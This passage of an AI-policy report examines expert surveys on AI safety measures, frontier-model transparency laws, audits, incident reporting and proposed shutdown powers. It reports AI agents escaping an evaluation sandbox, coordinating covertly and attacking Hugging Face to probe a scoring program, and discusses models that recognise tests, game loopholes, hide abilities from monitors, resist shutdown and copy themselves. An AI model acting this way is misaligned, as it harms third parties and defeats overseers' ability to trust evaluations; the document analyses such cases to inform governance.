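The experts also chose their preferred combination of measures, and each of the top three appeared in more than 40% of the combinations. Asking for a combination is a better test than asking about measures one at a time, when respondents can easily agree with all of them. It also suits measures that depend on each other, such as audits and a legal power to act on what the auditors find. But the result only counts how many experts chose each measure, so someone who expects a measure to remove 1% of the risk counts the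 same as someone who expects it to remove half.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had carried out a similar survey the year before. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts and received 51 responses. The survey covered companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents scored up to 50 statements about what these companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

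Respondents agreed with almost all of the proposed practices. The average score was 1.39, and only 4.5% of ratings expressed disagreement. For each of seven practices, 98% of respondents were in support. These included risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on how people use a model, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. Even the least popular proposal, that companies notify each other before deploying a powerful model, averaged 0.4.

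Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording increased agreement among respondents. For example, their survey included the statement that companies should commission audits before deploying powerful models, but didn't specify what the auditors may see or what happens if a model fails. Whether an audit law reduces the risk depends on those details. Respondents spent a median of 11 minutes on the survey, and the researchers didn't ask them to explain their scores.

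The oldest of the five studies is Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Open Philanthropy, a major funder in the field, commissioned the project. In October and November 2022, the think tank sent the survey to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, meaning AI policy work motivated by concern for the long-run future, and 107 responded. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than reducing the risk of an AI accident but broader than a single intervention. Cheaper malaria vaccines would be such a goal in global health. Respondents also described their overall plan for how humanity could manage advanced AI well, and estimated the risk of existential catastrophe.

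An answer to a question about funding combines several judgments. Someone might oppose funding a goal because achieving it would do little good, because no government would adopt the policies it requires, or because another donor already pays for the work. A funder may want this overall judgment, but nobody can tell from it how much a policy would reduce the risk.

Rethink Priorities also limited access to the results. At first it shared a summary only on request, and it kept rules on sharing the contents after it opened the folder to anyone with the link. In a comment under the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, a team member regretted that the survey predated ChatGPT and later events that had "majorly changed the landscape" of AI governance, and expected new readers to notice odd omissions.

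### Forecasts that depend on a policy

The forecasting company Metaculus came closest to asking experts which measures work. In 2023 it held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose open letter had just called for a six-month pause on leading AI development. About 20 forecasters, AI researchers and policy specialists took part, and on average five or six of them answered each question. They estimated how likely an event was with and without some other development, such as a new law.

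The workshop's participants put the chance that the United States would limit training compute by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and at 10% if it didn't. These figures measure how much a catastrophe would raise the chance of compute limits, and don't show whether the limits would reduce risk. The "moderate catastrophe" could be fairly mild, since it only had to prompt a public statement of concern from a head of state or senior minister in a country with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

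Metaculus reported estimates of how much two policies would reduce one risk. Programs such as Auto-GPT, which let a language model call itself repeatedly to carry out a task, had recently appeared, and participants worried that such programs might repeatedly improve their own software. They put the chance of this at 90% without restrictions on the interfaces through which software calls a model, 67% with restrictions, and 60% if the government also made it illegal to publish the most powerful models openly.

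Based on those numbers, interface restrictions would remove about a quarter of the chance of runaway self-improvement. A campaign that made the restrictions ten percentage points more likely would cut that chance by 2.3 points. But runaway self-improvement is only a step toward catastrophe, and the workshop's figures don't measure how often it would lead there. Participants also gave the restrictions only a 7% chance of being in place by 2027.

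Even with a larger panel, forecasts of this kind compare a world that has the policy with one that doesn't, and the two may differ in other ways. The workshop's 30% and 10% are an example. If a disaster makes compute restrictions much more likely, then a world with restrictions is more often one where AI has already proved dangerous. A forecaster could reasonably give that world a higher risk of catastrophe even if the restrictions lower it. The comparison can also make a policy look more effective than it is, because a country that passes a strict AI law may have a more capable government, which would have reduced the risk even without the law.

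The workshop also estimated a side effect of compute restrictions, which rating measures by agreement doesn't require people to consider. Participants put the chance of more than ten frontier developers in 2030 at 51%, rising to 68% under compute restrictions, because the leading companies could no longer pull away from the rest. More rivals could intensify the race, though the group thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh this. The estimate is shaky. On a separate question, the median forecast was only four leading developers when AI first transforms the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Metaculus itself advises readers not to treat the workshop's forecasts as fully authoritative.

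### Why agreement can mislead

Ranking measures by how many experts support them can put a weak measure above a strong one. Suppose 98 of 100 experts think an audit law would remove 1% of the hazard, and the other two think it would do nothing. Of the same experts, 55 think a licensing law would remove 40% of the hazard, and 45 think it would increase the hazard by 10%. Audits would rank higher on agreement, but on average the experts expect audits to remove just under 1% of the hazard and licensing to remove 17.5%. A cautious government might still prefer audits because nearly half the experts think licensing would do harm, but a table of agreement scores wouldn't show this tradeoff.

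Experts also tend to agree more on measures that companies already take. Schuett and colleagues drew some of their 50 statements from companies' current or planned practices, and they note that developers were already carrying out extensive risk assessments before deployment. This practice shared the highest score in the survey. A law requiring it would change little at a company that already does it well. The law could matter more later, if competition led the company to stop, but the survey didn't cover that.

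### Who answers the surveys

Many of the respondents worked for the organisations whose practices they were judging. Of the 51 people who answered Schuett and colleagues' survey, 25 worked at companies that aim to build AGI. Among the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 were at Google DeepMind, two at Open Philanthropy and one at the Centre for the Governance of AI itself. The researchers acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew.

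Company employees gave the list a higher average score than academics did (1.54 against 1.16), but they were less supportive of some of the more intrusive measures. They averaged 0.5 on notifying a government before deployment, compared with 1.5 for academics. They averaged 1.4 on stopping development when tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. The groups were small and neither gap was statistically significant, so these differences may be due to chance. But they are what one would expect if employees prefer safety work that their company controls.

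The 2025 Delphi panel depended much less on the companies, with only nine members from frontier developers. Its weakness is self-selection. Some experts nominated themselves, and a fifth of the 826 whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. The researchers warn that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts, and note that experts in the 2022 tournament gave higher estimates than superforecasters.

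Expert surveys should include insiders, because someone who has carried out an audit knows more than most people about how a developer could mislead an auditor. But support for audits in both the 2023 and 2024 surveys shouldn't count as two independent findings. Specialists in a small field read the same papers and often work together, so they may share the same mistaken assumptions.

### Measures missing from the options

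The surveys can't show that audits are better than a pause, because respondents never compared the two directly. In the 2024 study, the closest option to a pause was a set of thresholds for intolerable risk that would trigger a halt. Schuett and colleagues included a halt, which scored well, at 1.6, but it applied to a single company that had found dangerous capabilities in its own model. Rivals would be free to continue, so support for it is weak evidence about a law or treaty that stops everyone.

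A pause was one of four futures imagined at the Metaculus workshop. In the story that experts and forecasters wrote for it, a terrorist cell uses AI to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads to an international ban on training runs above roughly 10^28 operations. Participants used the four futures to decide which questions to forecast, but the published results include no estimate of the risk of catastrophe under such a ban. Participants gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs by 2030. That forecast concerns whether a milder agreement is achievable and has no bearing on how well a pause would work.

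The Delphi researchers mention a moratorium on frontier development as one possible response to a catastrophic risk that nobody can reduce in another way. They propose a separate Delphi study on how effective and feasible different mitigations are. To get a usable estimate, its organisers would have to describe one policy in detail, including who enforces it and what happens to a developer that fails to meet its requirements. They could ask experts to imagine that the policy came into force for reasons unrelated to AI danger, which would avoid the problem with the workshop's forecasts. Asking about extinction as well as a million deaths would show whether the experts expect the policy to help as much against the worst outcomes.

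Such a study wouldn't have to aim for consensus. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a two-round Delphi with European policymakers, researchers and campaign groups to identify the main tensions over how Europe should govern AI. For an audit law, knowing why experts disagree could be more useful than knowing their average estimate. If the sceptics think auditors will miss dangerous capabilities, researchers can test that by giving auditors models with known flaws. If they think officials will ignore the findings, better audits won't help, and the law needs to specify what must happen when a model fails an audit.

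## Testing, audits and incident reporting

The experts surveyed rated audits, tests and incident reports above almost everything else on their lists, but none of these makes a model safer by itself. A test has to find the dangerous ability, someone outside the company has to learn of it, and somebody has to change a decision as a result. If any step fails, the company uses or releases the model just as it would have without the rule.

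Because each step depends on the one before, their success rates multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests find half of the dangerous abilities in new models, outsiders learn of 60% of those findings, and 20% of what they learn changes a decision the company would otherwise have stuck to. The rule then removes 6% of the hazard (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2), just above the 5.3% that the audit campaign in the earlier example needed to beat the treaty campaign. Full disclosure, which lawmakers have mostly worked on so far, would raise the figure to 10%. Perfect tests would raise it to 12%, and changing a decision after every report would raise it to 30%.

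### What the rules require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* before the governor signed the bill. New York and Illinois then passed laws based on the same template. The EU's AI Act is older and has by far the largest fines. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

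| Instrument | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want state certification to assess AI | Meet the state's conditions; developers may choose to use them | State must certify by 1 January 2028 | None for a developer that doesn't use one |
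| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | State registry with standards for independence | Signed 9 September 2026 | None for a developer that commissions no audit |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Largely as SB 53 | Largely as SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, but report incidents within 72 hours and commission a yearly outside audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
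| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of such models in the EU; stricter duties generally above 10^25 operations | Document the model; above the higher level, test it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Auditor by 31 December 2026; board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 | None |

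Sources differ on New York's threshold for a catastrophe. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 100 people, compared with 50 in the other two states. That figure may predate the amendment to New York's act, because *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the Illinois thresholds as closely tracking the amended version.

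The state penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a smaller share for bigger companies. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could face a penalty of up to $1.5 billion under the EU's rules, but only $1 million for the same failure in California. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

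No federal law or regulation requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills to require it have stalled in Congress, as Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in a Project Syndicate commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The White House has also proposed overriding state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed that proposal in July as not yet enacted.

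### Tests that a model can recognise

The first step is weak partly for technical reasons. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and have become more likely to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that recognises an evaluation could behave well until it is over. The developer would then record a low score for dangerous behaviour in good faith, an auditor would confirm that the company ran the test as planned, and the public would get an accurate account of a misleading result.

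Requiring developers to disclose test results can't fix this flaw in the tests. The EU's rules come closest because they require state-of-the-art evaluations, but even those currently have the flaw. Mengesha cites work by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, which found that even sophisticated capability tests fail to capture how risk develops in practice, particularly when attackers adapt or conditions change quickly. A law could at least require developers to report how they checked whether a model had noticed it was being tested, so that readers know how far to trust a reassuring score.

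The states leave the choice of tests to the companies. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't set those thresholds. Two developers could test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions while both complying with the act.

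OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework that includes severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and conditions on government purchases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal presents these obligations as a list when they form a sequence, with prerequisites that the proposal doesn't state. For example, an auditor can't say whether a model passed until somebody has defined what counts as passing, and an agency can't refuse to buy unsafe models until the results are comparable.

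### Models in use before release

Most public duties start when a company deploys a model. Illinois defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for research, development or evaluation. A company that uses a new model only for its own work therefore doesn't have to publish a report on it. This period of internal use could be long and dangerous. OpenAI's blueprint says the company already sees early signs of AI speeding up AI development, which gives any developer a reason to use its best model internally first.

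Illinois and California do cover this period, but less openly. In Illinois, the safety framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A large developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. An official therefore reads a company's summary of its own assessment, perhaps three months after the risky work began, and has no access to the model.

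Evaluators who work inside the company could see much more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator on site could watch a training run go wrong and ask for another test the same day. How much this helps depends on terms that the company sets under a voluntary pledge, above all whether the evaluator may tell a regulator what happened without the company's permission, and whether the company can remove an evaluator it finds inconvenient.

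Employees also see a model early. California bans retaliation against workers who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that whistleblowers are also entitled to monthly updates on the investigation. But the Illinois act gives special protections only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

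### The Hugging Face attack

In a serious incident between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

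A short reporting deadline wouldn't have closed that gap. Under the Illinois rule, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that a critical incident has occurred. So even if the rule had applied, OpenAI could have waited until 23 July, ten days after the attack ended. Better monitoring of the agents during the test would have helped. Illinois and California also let members of the public report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face could write to the state directly. But Illinois officials are only required to review reports from developers, and may choose whether to read the others.

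It isn't clear that the attack would count as any of the four kinds of critical safety incident that Illinois recognises. Two of them, stolen or altered model weights and loss of control, require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which by definition threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. No reported harm from the attack comes near that. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A company could dispute that the attack met either condition.

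California's law, SB 53, was already in force in July and has a similar list. Legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to the State Assembly analysis. This is a poor design for existential risk, because the most useful warning is a near miss in which nobody gets hurt. If OpenAI did file a report, the public would have no right to see it, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The state publishes only anonymised totals in a yearly report to the legislature and governor (Mayer Brown, 2025), and other developers would learn little from these about how to avoid the same mistake.

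The public learned the details from outside investigators. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. If so, the habit of exploiting loopholes in tests had led them to break into another company's systems.

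The incident changed some decisions. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. On 4 August the White House met AI companies about a framework for reviewing frontier models before launch, though SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported no plan to publish the details. The Accord that followed in September specifically calls for companies to ensure that their models don't hack technical systems in unintended ways. Publicity seems to have influenced these decisions more than any reporting statute did, but it might not have if the victim had been a small company with a reason to keep quiet.

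### The Australian Medicare case

OpenAI learned in August 2026 of a breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government in September. A reporting deadline can shorten such delays, but the American state laws would have been of little use to Australia, because they would cover a breach that injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion only if it fit their narrow category for deception.

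The reports also don't go directly to foreign victims. Illinois developers report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, who may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and national security before sharing anything. A rule requiring developers to notify whoever runs the affected system, in any country, would be simple to write and would inform the people best placed to limit the damage.

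In September the United States and China agreed on a channel between their governments for AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin argue in Delo that neither government can use it well unless its own companies supply the necessary information.

### Auditors whom the audited company pays

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents as part of a broader shift away from relying on companies' self-reporting. The act bans any financial interest between the auditor and the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

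But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Although no payment depends on the findings, the developer may hire a different firm the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises. It then publishes the report with redactions, and the act entitles state officials only to that redacted version.

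The scope of the audit is a bigger limitation. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has substantially complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. This kind of audit is good at catching a company that breaks its own rules, but it does little about rules that were too lax from the start. For example, a company might decide that a model becomes dangerous only when it can design a new pathogen entirely without human help. If its model can guide a biology student through nine tenths of the work, the auditor can still truthfully report compliance as long as the company follows its framework.

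On paper, the Accord gives auditors a more useful task. Each signatory agrees to have an outsider assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The work should also start sooner. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said after a December meeting that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. That is a year before the Illinois audits begin. But auditors would again measure each company against its own intentions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies promise to meet and agree on standards.

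METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how hard it is for an evaluator to be independent, even when it has no wish to please the developer. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and did the work with a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. A related model might share the blind spots the investigators were looking for. METR still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so accepting free access doesn't always lead to a lenient report. But a developer can decline the next request, and few non-profits could pay that much themselves for every investigation.

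Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay the auditors. California has taken a smaller step with two laws of September 2026, which set up state certification for verification organisations and a registry of auditors with independence standards, as CIO Dive reported. These laws could raise the quality of audits, but they don't require developers to hire the certified organisations or registered auditors, and developers with something to hide are the least likely to do so voluntarily.

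### What government testers can do

A government laboratory doesn't depend on a developer for its income. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements that let it evaluate frontier models before and after release. But its leadership was unsettled. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the centre's previous director had been in the job for four days.

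An executive order in June went further towards routine reviews before launch. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the signed order allows the government 30 days with covered models, down from 90 in a draft. Trump had put off signing the 90-day version after pushback from industry. Thirty days may be enough for a standard set of cyber and biology tests, but it leaves little time to follow up a strange result, and even less to find out whether a model is behaving differently because it recognises the test.

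Money is a tighter constraint. Lee and Hedlin put the US centre's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. Split equally among the American models, the US centre's whole budget would come to about $254,000 each. Model access for METR's Hugging Face investigation cost $400,000, so one such study of each model would cost $23.6 million before paying any staff. Most models don't need that much scrutiny, and developers may give the government free access. Even so, a centre of this size must choose between examining a few models closely and examining many superficially.

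The British institute has more money but less authority over the companies, since nearly all the leading ones are abroad. China's government has extensive power over technology firms, but some of its agencies lack the technical capacity to judge frontier models, and many of the best specialists work in research institutes that can't demand access. These tests can reduce the risk only if the people who understand a model have the right to examine it and their findings promptly reach the people with authority over the developer.

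### Findings that bind nobody

Even if an audit works as intended and finds that a model is dangerous, the Illinois act doesn't require the developer to withdraw it. The auditor can recommend improvements, the attorney general can sue if the developer has broken its own framework, and a court can impose a fine. Any power to halt a model comes from other laws. Audits are also annual, so the model may have been in public use for months before the auditor reports the danger.

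A developer can also change the framework. It may raise a threshold after a model passes it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Mengesha describes a similar allowance in Anthropic's transparency proposals, under which a developer can lower its safeguards if a rival passes a capability threshold without them. Such a rule states its conditions openly, but it allows weaker safeguards during a race, when developers are under the most pressure to weaken them.

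The Accord makes each company's board responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. This could help because directors who have received a written warning can't later claim ignorance, and a committee that meets without the chief executive may be willing to delay a launch. But the decision still rests with people whose duty is to the company. The Accord doesn't require the company to tell a regulator what its auditor found, and it sets no deadline for reporting incidents.

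### Foundation or reassurance

Supporters of these laws can reasonably answer that officials need test results and incident records before they can make good use of a power to halt models. Illinois gives their case some support, because within a year of California's law it adopted the same definitions and added the audits that California had left out. Illinois has also tried to stop a weaker federal standard from replacing its own, by allowing a federal rule to stand in for its act only if that rule requires equivalent audits.

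Information may also help companies restrain themselves. Mengesha draws on experiments, modelled on climate change, in which players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When nobody knows exactly where the danger point is, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. He argues that transparency may substantially improve coordination even without any legal commitment. He proposes a registry that would make companies reveal how a warning would lead to a particular action, which would give rivals much more to rely on than a framework describing a company's general approach to incidents.

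There is also evidence for the charge of false reassurance. The day after the signing, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in a post reproduced by The Western Journal that the Accord ought to reassure people about how each lab's systems will behave. The companies had not yet even agreed on a date for hiring the auditors. Such statements could delay a binding law by persuading legislators that the problem is under control. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but any such delay belongs in the s term of the formula as added risk.

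The state laws' requirements may also come too late. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028 and the state's first report on incidents by January 2029, so neither can help prevent a catastrophe that comes earlier. The Accord's audits could arrive in time, but they depend on the goodwill of the companies being audited.

On this evidence, transparency is necessary for most stronger controls on developers, but its own effect on existential risk is probably small. It has clearly made more information available. There is no evidence yet that a mandatory report or audit has changed what a frontier developer builds, partly because the rules are so new and the reports are secret. Legislators could make such changes more likely with little effort by counting near misses as incidents, giving regulators the unredacted audit, and stating in advance which findings require a developer to stop and wait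 for an answer.

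## Legal power to stop a dangerous model

An audit that uncovers a dangerous ability helps only if someone can make the developer stop. Legislators can require a licence before a company trains or releases a model, let a regulator order a halt after finding a danger, or make the developer pay for the harm so that continuing costs more than stopping. These approaches differ most when nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous. Under a licence requirement, the developer cannot train or release the model until an official is satisfied, while under the other two it can continue until a regulator has grounds to act or a victim sues.

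### Licences

To get a licence, a developer has to convince an agency that its model is safe enough. The agency takes weeks or months to decide, using the developer's tests and any it can run itself. If it wrongly refuses, people go without a useful model for a while and the company can apply again, but a wrong approval lets a dangerous model reach the public with the government's endorsement. Licensing also relies heavily on tests that models increasingly recognise, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

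Delaying a safe model by mistake costs far less than releasing one that causes a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a three-month delay to a model that turns out to be safe costs the economy $20 billion, and a catastrophe costs $100 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if its chance of averting the catastrophe is more than one in 5,000. But delaying one developer averts nothing if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, so a licensing requirement is much more valuable if it covers all the leading companies.

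The United States has no formal licence for AI models. The June 2026 executive order that set up government testing before release expressly ruled out using the order to create one. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this and the administration's other steps amount to a licensing system in practice. If so, the system serves both developers and safety poorly, because companies can't prepare for an unpublished standard.

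Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House, has proposed something much closer to a true licence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. The government would test high-risk systems in isolated facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. The tests before release matter more for existential risk than the charter, because a company could build several generations of models in ten years, and an approval in year one would reveal little about a model trained in year eight.

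### Two bills for emergency orders

On 23 July 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would let a regulator halt a model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large AI companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use those means. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, mainly concerns transparency and audits but also includes an emergency power. The table follows Lieu's 13 July draft for the *AI Kill Switch Act* and, for the *FRONTIER Act*'s emergency power, the summary in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

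| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of Commerce |
| Grounds | A listed incident has occurred outside testing | A written finding that a model presents a present or impending catastrophic risk |
| What the order can stop | Running the model and giving people access to it; the draft lists no power over training | Development, deployment or internal use |
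| Main companies covered | Those with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from models that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Developers of models above 10^26 operations |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Civil or criminal penalties |

The FRONTIER Act has better timing because the Secretary could stop a training run before anyone has been hurt, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. But a finding that catastrophe is "imminent" is hard to justify. An official who sees a model deceive its developers may believe that its successor will be dangerous in a year and still be unable to make that finding.

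The Kill Switch Act sets a lower threshold for acting after an incident. The incidents it lists include unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage, but some need not harm anyone. For example, the Secretary could act if a model interfered with an instruction to shut down or hid an ability from the software that monitors it. California's and Illinois's reporting rules partly leave out these near misses.

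Under the draft, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A mistaken order could cut off a hospital or a power company that depends on the model, so the Secretary must consider that danger when writing the rules, along with ways to move users to a backup or an earlier version. The draft provides no compensation for a wrongful shutdown and no way to challenge a Secretary who wrongly fails to act, which is the more dangerous mistake.

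### Whether the bills would have covered the Hugging Face attack

The draft Kill Switch Act excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it may not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still structured testing, a term the draft leaves undefined. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding that the exclusion ends once a model reaches anyone else's systems.

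The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report to the Commerce Department. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, and reads one of them as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. But Commerce could not have used its emergency powers to halt the model unless it also found an imminent catastrophic risk.

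The Kill Switch Act's penalty may also be too small to make a company comply. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an order would cost it roughly 15% of its revenue. If a shutdown stopped most of its sales, paying the fine would be cheaper than complying. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to go to court, and few executives would defy a judge, but that would take time, and there may not be much time if a model is out of control.

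A shutdown order also can't stop copies that the developer doesn't control, such as a downloaded open-weight model or one that has copied itself to computers rented under a false name.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, doubts that the government could use such a law in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might only meet the official standard instead of competing on safety. This is a fair worry about any minimum standard, but it assumes that companies would otherwise do more, and competition also pushes them to do less. The article reports fears that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed the attack, so its main provisions can't have been a response.

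A milder Senate bill from John Kennedy, a Republican, would require a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul blocked it by objecting, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. Lieu's bill largely avoids that problem with its cost and revenue thresholds. Kennedy's bill would add little if the company didn't want to stop, which is the case that matters most.

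### The European Union's power to restrict a model

The European Commission can already take AI models off the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it tell the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model first, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access, which can include source code. A provider that refuses access or ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

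Before requesting any measure, the Commission's AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Negotiating first lowers the risk of banning a safe model by mistake, but it suits a dispute over inadequate safeguards better than an emergency.

The Commission does not appear to have restricted or fined a general-purpose model under these powers. This is weak evidence that the powers have failed, because they are only a few months old and a provider may quietly change a model during a dialogue with the Commission to avoid a recall. The act's limited scope is a more serious problem. The act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. A company could train a dangerous system in Texas and use it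 only for its own research without needing the Commission's agreement.

### Who should hold the power: Washington or the states

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal power to halt models, but as introduced it would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors argue that companies need one clear standard instead of differing state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill does not list state licences or shutdown orders among the barred duties, though a court might reject a state licence that depended on an audit.

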